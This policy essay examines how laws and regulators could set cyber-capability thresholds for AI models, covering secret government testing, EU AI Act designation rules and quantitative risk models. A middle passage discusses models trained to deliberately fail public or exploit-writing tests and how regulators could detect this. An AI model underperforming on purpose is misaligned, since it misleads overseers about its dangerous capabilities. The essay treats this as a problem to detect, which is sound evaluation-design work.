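Some developers know more about the framework than others. Before the August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies officials hadn't briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The preview also largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The exemption protects them for now, but they would need to know the terms if the government extended the program to open models.

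The NSA also has a reason to set the threshold low, because the government can ask to see covered models early. In late August the agency's deputy director said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The same article cites reporting that the agency was using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test US military networks and look for weaknesses in those of rival states. There is no public evidence that the NSA has set the threshold low, but the public wouldn't see such evidence if the threshold were classified.

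### A basis for mandatory review

In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a researcher at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sees the benchmark as the most promising part of the order. The article compares it with proposals for an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. A common objection to such an agency is that nobody can measure most AI risks well enough to set a legal threshold. The researcher argues that cyber is an exception because a vulnerability "either exists and the model exploits it, or it doesn't." On this view, the government has already solved the technical problem and now needs to make the review compulsory, because a voluntary program can't bind a developer that is reckless or stops cooperating.

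The point about voluntary programs is hard to dispute. The point about measurement is true of a single task, since whether a model exploited one flaw is a factual question. It is not true of a threshold, because someone still has to choose where to set it and under what conditions to test.

Secrecy would also be a bigger problem under a mandatory law than in a voluntary program. A developer that distrusts the test can leave a voluntary program, but under a mandatory law it would have to accept the result or challenge it. A court could hear classified evidence in private, but the developer would still need some way to respond to it. Before the benchmark could become the basis of a mandatory law, the government would have to let someone outside the NSA check it.

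### Who could check a classified test

An assessor with access to classified material could do some of that checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofits that do research for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

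These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centers already work for the Department of Defense.

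The proposal deals well with pressure from AI companies but less well with pressure from the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which sponsors the centers, and the NSA sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the Federation names. A center might worry about its next contract if it told its main customer that the customer's test was badly designed. The centers would probably be good at finding technical faults, such as a broken task, but less reliable at resisting a decision that senior officials badly wanted.

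The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role by law and give CAISI the lead on evaluation. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so this would move the test away from an agency that wants the models for its own operations. But Commerce also imposed the June export controls, and CAISI would still answer to the same president.

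### Between a public test and a secret one

De Mooy suggests learning from export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government has published thresholds for these products, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company could check its product against the threshold before selling it.

A company can read the length of a key from its own design, but it has to run a test to learn how well a model hacks. An AI law that published only a pass mark would therefore give poor notice. It would also need to publish the kind of task, the test conditions and a set of practice tasks. Several designs fall between full publication and the current US system:

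| Design | What a developer knows beforehand | How it can contest a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | Every task and the pass mark | By rerunning the test | Easy to train for, and may help attackers |
| Public criteria with private tasks | The kind of task, the conditions, the pass mark and some practice tasks | By asking for a test on fresh tasks | A developer can still train against the whole category |
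| Secret test with cleared assessors | That a threshold exists | Through the assessors | The assessors may depend on the government |
| Secret test with written reasons | That a threshold exists | By answering the reasons before another authority | Officials may remove too much from the reasons |
| Executive Order 14409 | What officials choose to share | No right under the order | Mistakes may go unnoticed |

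Public criteria with private tasks look like the best starting point. Students taking an exam similarly know the syllabus and have seen old papers, but they haven't seen this year's questions. The sample clause with the National Cyber Task Bank already works this way, because the laboratory draws tasks that the developer has never seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in select areas.

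The regulator could also use the public practice tasks to detect gaming. Suppose a model gets 400 public tasks and 400 private ones of the same kind and difficulty. If it solves 45% of the public tasks, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 7 points only one time in 20. A model that solves 45% of the public tasks and 60% of the private ones has probably learned to fail on the public ones. If a model instead does much better on the public tasks, it has probably seen the answers. The law could state the permitted gap, as Europe does for cars, and use the private score when the gap is larger.

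If the regulator runs a private test on the developer's servers, the developer can read every task in its logs. To keep the tasks secret, the regulator should run the model on its own machines or use each task only once, which is expensive. It could still get some use from old tasks by publishing them once the software makers had fixed the software flaws in them. Outside researchers could then look for broken tasks, and developers would get new practice material.

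Private tasks also don't stop a developer from training its model to fail at exploit writing in general. An unannounced set of different tasks, such as stealing passwords or moving through a network, would sometimes catch this. The regulator could keep that set entirely secret and use it only to decide which models need a closer look, so no company would be penalized over a test it couldn't see.

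When the government relies on secret tasks, the developer should have someone who can examine them. British courts sometimes hear secret evidence with a "special advocate," a security-cleared lawyer who represents a person's interests but usually can't discuss the evidence with them after seeing it. That restriction would be a serious problem in an AI case, because the company's engineers would be the people most likely to notice if a model appeared to pass because of a badly configured server. It would be better to clear two or three of those engineers and let them read the transcripts on government premises.

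Written reasons are cheaper and would help every developer. In a useful notice, the agency might state that the model solved 58% of 400 tasks, with a 95% interval of 53% to 63%, and list the tools, the budget and the score for each kind of task. A company could then object, without seeing any of the tasks, that the testers had used the wrong version of the model. But the agency shouldn't send a notice after every informal trial, because a developer could use repeated notices to work out what the test contained.

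De Mooy wants developers to receive an explanation like this, with narrow redactions and a right of appeal to another government authority. De Mooy also wants a time limit on reviews. If the government hadn't decided by then, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. A dangerous model could be released because the testers were slow, but without a deadline officials could block a model indefinitely and never have to explain why.

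The public could learn a lot from much less information. De Mooy suggests publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would not help anyone train for the test or attack a network.

The government could adopt several of these changes without amending the order. It could decide that written reasons are "appropriate" for every developer whose model it assesses, and publish the framework with the sensitive parts removed.

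## Combining a test with judgment

Any test will classify some models wrongly, whether the government publishes it or keeps it secret. A law can let officials or courts correct those errors, but a developer then can't rely entirely on its model's score. The five main ways to combine a test with judgment differ in who can overrule the test, in which direction, and when.

### A test that can only bring a model in

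In the simplest design, a high score brings a model under the law, but a low score isn't treated as proof that the model lacks dangerous abilities. A model may score low only because the testers used weak tools. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from UC Berkeley, likewise says that evaluations typically give only lower bounds on a model's abilities.

The design stops a developer from presenting a low score as a certificate of safety. But if the law has no other way to cover a model that scores 30%, the low score still exempts it. The legislature therefore has to add a second route to coverage, and then no developer can ever get a definite answer that its model is not covered. The design also doesn't prevent false alarms, such as a model that scores well only because the test had no defenders.

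### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The EU's law has a second route and a way out. It covers "systemic risk" in general, not just cyber risk, but a cyber law could copy its structure.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities," assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

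Computing power is a crude but convenient measure of danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but usually can't measure a model's capabilities until training is over. The paper also warns that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose.

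Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. This can mean notifying before training is complete, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Orrick. With its notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the category.

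The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Under *Article 90*, the panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons. The criteria are in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power among them. Benchmark results and the number of users are also criteria.

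This design can correct a test that wrongly flags a model as well as one that misses a hazard. A cyber version might presume that any model scoring 50% on a hacking test is hazardous, but let the developer show that the score came from a broken task. Officials could also designate a model that scored 20% but had helped a criminal group break into a bank. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had strong powers to find such cases. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

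This approach leaves developers uncertain, because the annex lists what the European Commission will consider but not how much each factor counts. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive," but doesn't say how much autonomy that takes. The Commission's guidelines on the Act aren't binding, according to its *General FAQ*, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. More detailed criteria may take a while. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document from February that listed the designation criteria among the work the Commission had de-prioritized.

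A developer that thinks its designation is wrong has to wait six months to request a reassessment, by which time it may have replaced the model. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

American state laws avoid this uncertainty by omitting the second route. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations and include no explicit power to designate a model below it. So a model trained with half that amount is outside both laws even if it is very good at hacking. Such models may become common. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that developers can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability, and that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer questions rather than during training.

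### A number beside a general offense

British drink-driving law uses two offenses. For decades, prosecutors had to prove that alcohol had impaired a driver's ability to drive properly. In 1967 Parliament made it a separate offense to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood. Driving well is not a defense to the newer offense, and a driver under the limit can still be convicted of the older one if there is enough evidence of impairment.

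An AI law could similarly prohibit the release of any model that scores 50% or more on a named test unless the developer has added certain safeguards. A second clause could prohibit releasing a model without adequate safeguards if the developer knew, or should have known, that it could carry out serious attacks. The first clause would make most cases easy to prove. The second would discourage a developer from training its model to score 49% and releasing it while staff were reporting that it could shut down a power station.

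Under this design, unlike under Article 51, no official has to classify the model in advance. A court decides afterwards, using evidence such as internal emails and incident logs. That requires fewer staff and avoids delaying releases, but it may leave a dangerous model in use until it has hurt someone. The general clause also brings back the vagueness of phrases like "serious attacks," so a legislature would be wise to attach civil penalties to it rather than prison sentences.

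A regulator can test a stored copy of an AI model years after its release, whereas a driver must be tested for alcohol before sobering up. Better tools may by then get a higher score out of the model than anyone could have got when it was released, so a court should judge the developer by the methods available at release.

The closest American precedent is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order combined a general definition with a numerical threshold. The general definition covered models that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation." For the order's reporting duties, however, a placeholder threshold of 10^26 training operations applied until the Commerce Department replaced it,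 with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. During that time, a model below the applicable threshold was exempt from the reporting duties even if it met the general definition.

The effect of a second test also depends on whether the legislature joins it to the first with "or" or "and." Adding a test with "or" catches hazards that the first one misses, while adding it with "and" removes false alarms but can cause more hazards to be missed. In May 2024, California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with enough computing power to be expected to match such a model's 2024 performance. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

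### A pass mark below the feared level

A legislature that doesn't want officials or courts to decide how models are classified can set a lower threshold to allow for underestimates. Suppose it fears models that can solve 50% of a set of tasks. Suppose also that testers with modest budgets usually understate a model's success rate by 8 points, and that better tools typically add another 6 points within a year of release. An attacker could then use a model that scores 36% today to solve 50% of the tasks next year, so the threshold should be 36%.

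European car law allows a tolerance in the opposite direction, letting cars emit somewhat more on the road than in the laboratory. OpenAI came closer to this design when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out, although it didn't use a number.

A lower mark keeps nearly all the legal certainty of a plain test but causes more false alarms, because many models that score between 36% and 50% will never become dangerous. A rule could make those false alarms less burdensome by attaching light duties to the lower mark, such as a larger test and a report to the regulator, and requiring the expensive safeguards only at 50%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also recommends intermediate limits below a red line, so that people have warning before a model reaches it.

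The margin helps only if the test measures roughly the right thing. A model that performs poorly on its own but is very useful to a skilled criminal might score 8%, and a pass mark low enough to catch it would cover nearly every model.

### A broad law with a replaceable test

The fifth design puts a general definition in the statute, which is hard to change, and the test in an annex that an agency can revise. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this division could give the US Congress "the best of both worlds." Legislators set the definition's basic meaning and give it democratic authority, while specialists keep the test up to date.

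Export controls on supercomputers show what happens when a technical test becomes outdated. In the 1990s, the United States defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency therefore needs the power to replace a test as well as adjust its threshold. Under the final version of SB 1047, an agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the $100 million cost floor or the basic approach.

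The EU gives its regulator more freedom to update the criteria. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technology makes this necessary, and Article 52 lets it update the designation criteria in the annex. It makes these changes through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as Maldonado points out. Even if a reassessment shows that a threshold is wrong, legislators have to pass a new law to change it.

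The threshold of 10^26 operations may need to change soon. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with a process for regular updates.

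Updating a rule is slow in the United States even when an agency has the power to do it. The agency normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them, and then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that reaching a final rule takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. The best reported Cybench score rose from 25% to 100% in nine months, so an agency that began replacing that benchmark at the start might still have been reading comments when it stopped being useful. Congress can shorten these steps or set deadlines. Agencies can also skip some steps for "good cause," as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on advanced chips.

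Courts are another obstacle. Until 2024, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In the Institute's example, the Department of Energy decided in 2010 that "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the law ambiguous and deferred to the department. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this deference, so a court today would probably decide for itself which reading was better. If an agency inferred from a general AI law that it could define "serious cyber capability" as a score of 50% on its chosen test, a court could reject that definition.

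Congress can avoid most of this by stating explicitly that the agency may define the term and change the definition. A court might still want clear permission for a big change, such as a switch from computing power to hacking scores that brought a whole industry under a licensing system. The safest law would therefore name the kinds of evidence the agency may use, including hacking tests, discoveries of zero-days and records of real attacks.

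Under this design, the threshold could change while a developer is building a model. A company could plan around a 50% threshold and learn just before release that it is now 40%. The agency could reduce the problem by giving six months' notice of ordinary changes and keeping a faster procedure for emergencies. It would also need to publish its reasons, because companies, as well as officials who want more control, would press it to change the threshold.

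### Turning descriptions into probabilities

All five designs need someone to decide where the danger begins, and two recent proposals try to calculate it. The first is *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which reviewed the cyber thresholds in companies' safety policies and found five common faults:

- They concentrate on spectacular new attacks, such as the automatic takeover of a fully patched network, and may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary ones.
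- They treat danger as a yes-or-no matter instead of a probability.
- They use vague words such as "meaningful."
- They lack a clear baseline. A company that compares each model with the last one can find every step acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.
- They often don't say whether the threshold concerns the model alone or the model in the hands of an expert.

A few companies have used numerical thresholds. Magic, which builds coding models, set one at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. In its early framework, OpenAI proposed a threshold of more than doubling an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks, but it later dropped the figure, and the paper doesn't establish why.

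The paper proposes Bayesian networks as a remedy. In a Bayesian network, each uncertain fact is a node with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which facts affect which others. When new evidence changes the probabilities at one node, those at the connected nodes change too.

The paper's example is phishing. Its network runs from things like the AI's command of language and the quality of the company's email filter to whether an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram is only an illustration, but invented numbers show how it would work. Suppose an attacker using AI writes a convincing email 60% of the time. A convincing email gets past the filter 30% of the time, and an employee who receives it opens it 40% of the time. For a clumsy email, both figures are 10%. The chance that an employee opens any one email is

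(0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 7.6%

Without AI, the attacker writes a convincing email only 20% of the time, and the chance falls to 3.2%. If the company then buys a better filter, which lets in 15% of the convincing emails instead of 30%, the chance with AI drops from 7.6% to 4%. The model now adds much less to the risk, but a capability test can't show this because the model's abilities haven't changed.

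Real evidence could supply some of the numbers. In an experiment the paper cites, people clicked on the links in 54% of fully automated, personalized phishing messages, about the same rate as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, a Claude model used as a detector caught 97.25% of phishing messages with no false positives. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, although much of that rise came before capable chatbots existed.

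The paper acknowledges that there is no standard method for converting a test score into a probability, that data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats. Its sample threshold refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape," which is the kind of vague wording the paper criticizes. Someone would have to decide how large the shift must be before a network could estimate its probability, and society would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate.

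### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and put numbers into working models of nine kinds of attack. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

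The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each necessary stage of the attack. The researchers first used historical data and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report flaws.

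Nobody has measured that link between tasks and attacks, so experts had to estimate it. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts each gave up to 50 estimates with ranges. They discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution of yearly losses.

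Estimated losses with the best AI of October 2025 were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and they were higher still with an AI that could solve every task. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios. This finding is useful because a hacking test gives little information about how many people will try an attack or how often.

The estimates are unreliable. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates of added risk for a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could. AI appeared to reduce losses in two scenarios, perhaps partly because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges. One human expert entered a figure that was a third of the baseline, perhaps because they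 overlooked the baseline. Errors also compound because the four quantities are multiplied together. If each is 50% too high, the estimated loss is about five times what it should be (1.5^4).

The benchmarks limit the models too. The largest increase with 2025 AI was in amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Cybench is also now saturated, so it can no longer show how much more risk newer AI models add. Murray and colleagues also assume in their models that defenders don't adapt. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and published them mainly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

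### Could a regulator enforce a risk estimate?

A law that covered any model expected to add $1 billion to yearly cyber losses would be very hard to enforce. The regulator's experts might estimate $3 billion and the developer's $300 million, and a judge would have no test to rerun. The law could also cover one model but not another equally capable one because different panels assessed them.

A legislature could fix this by writing one version of the network into the law, with every probability filled in. Any laboratory would then get the same answer from the same scores. But only the AI model's test results could change from case to case, so the law would in effect set a pass mark through a more complicated calculation. It would be simpler for officials to use the risk model themselves to choose the pass mark. If losses become intolerable once AI models solve 40% of the tasks, officials can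 write 40% into the annex and publish the calculation as their reasons.

A regulator could also use the estimates to justify a designation. A court would then ask whether officials had considered the right evidence and explained their decision, which is easier to judge than whether the true figure is $3 billion. Finally, the law could require each large developer to maintain a risk model, list its assumptions, and update it after major incidents. The regulator could enforce those duties without agreeing with the model's results.

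### When a designation power is worth its cost

An invented example compares a test alone with a test plus a power to designate models. Suppose there are 100 models to classify, 20 of them hazardous. The test catches 15 of the hazardous models and wrongly covers 8 harmless ones. That leaves 77 models outside the test, including 5 hazardous ones. Using the power to designate, officials add 3 of those 5 but also 2 harmless models by mistake.

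If a missed hazard costs 10 units and a false alarm costs 1, the totals are

Test alone: (5 × 10) + (8 × 1) = 58

Test with designation: (2 × 10) + (10 × 1) = 30

The power saves 28 units. But the developers of all 77 models now have to plan for possible designation, perhaps by paying for legal advice or delaying a launch. The power is worth having if this costs less than 28 ÷ 77, or about 0.36 units per model. If a false alarm costs a company $5 million, that limit is about $1.8 million per model.

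The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| What changes | Test alone | Test with designation | Highest acceptable cost of uncertainty per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 30 | 0.36 |
| A missed hazard costs 100 | 508 | 210 | 3.87 |
| A missed hazard costs 3 | 23 | 16 | 0.09 |
| A false alarm costs 5 | 90 | 70 | 0.26 |
| The test catches 19 hazards and wrongly covers 4 models; officials find the last hazard and make 2 mistakes | 14 | 6 | 0.10 |
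| Officials find only 1 more hazard and make 12 mistakes | 58 | 60 | None |

The test alone works better in the last case even if uncertainty does no harm, because the officials do more harm than good. It also works better if uncertainty does 0.2 units of harm per model and either the test is very good or a missed hazard is only three times as bad as a false alarm. For attacks that could kill people or shut down hospitals, a missed hazard is probably much more than ten times as bad, and the officials' power would justify a lot of uncertainty.

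A lower pass mark might do better than either. Suppose it catches 18 of the hazardous models and wrongly covers 20 harmless ones, for a total of 40 units. That is worse than the 30 units with designation, but a lower pass mark creates no extra uncertainty. It becomes the best of the three options once uncertainty adds more than about 0.13 units per model (10 ÷ 77).

The same losses explain why a law should make developers prove their case when they contest a test result. A procedure that corrected all 8 of the test's false alarms would avoid 8 units of loss, but if it also cleared one hazardous model, it would add 10.

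Legislators can also reduce the uncertainty. They could let a developer ask in advance whether officials plan to designate its model, require an answer within 30 days, and allow a later designation only on new evidence. Or they could limit the power to models that score at least 30% on the test. Suppose 20 of the 77 models do, and officials find 2 of the hazards instead of 3 while still making 2 mistakes. The power saves only 18 units, but it creates uncertainty about only 20 models. If uncertainty subtracts 0.3 units per model, the narrow power has a net gain of 12 units, compared with about 5 for the broad one. If it subtracts only 0.1, the broad power has the larger net gain, about 20 units compared with 16. The hazard that the narrow power misses could be a model that scores 8% alone but makes a skilled criminal far more effective. Legislators who worry most about that kind of attacker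 should accept the broader power or let evidence from a real attack override the 30% limit.
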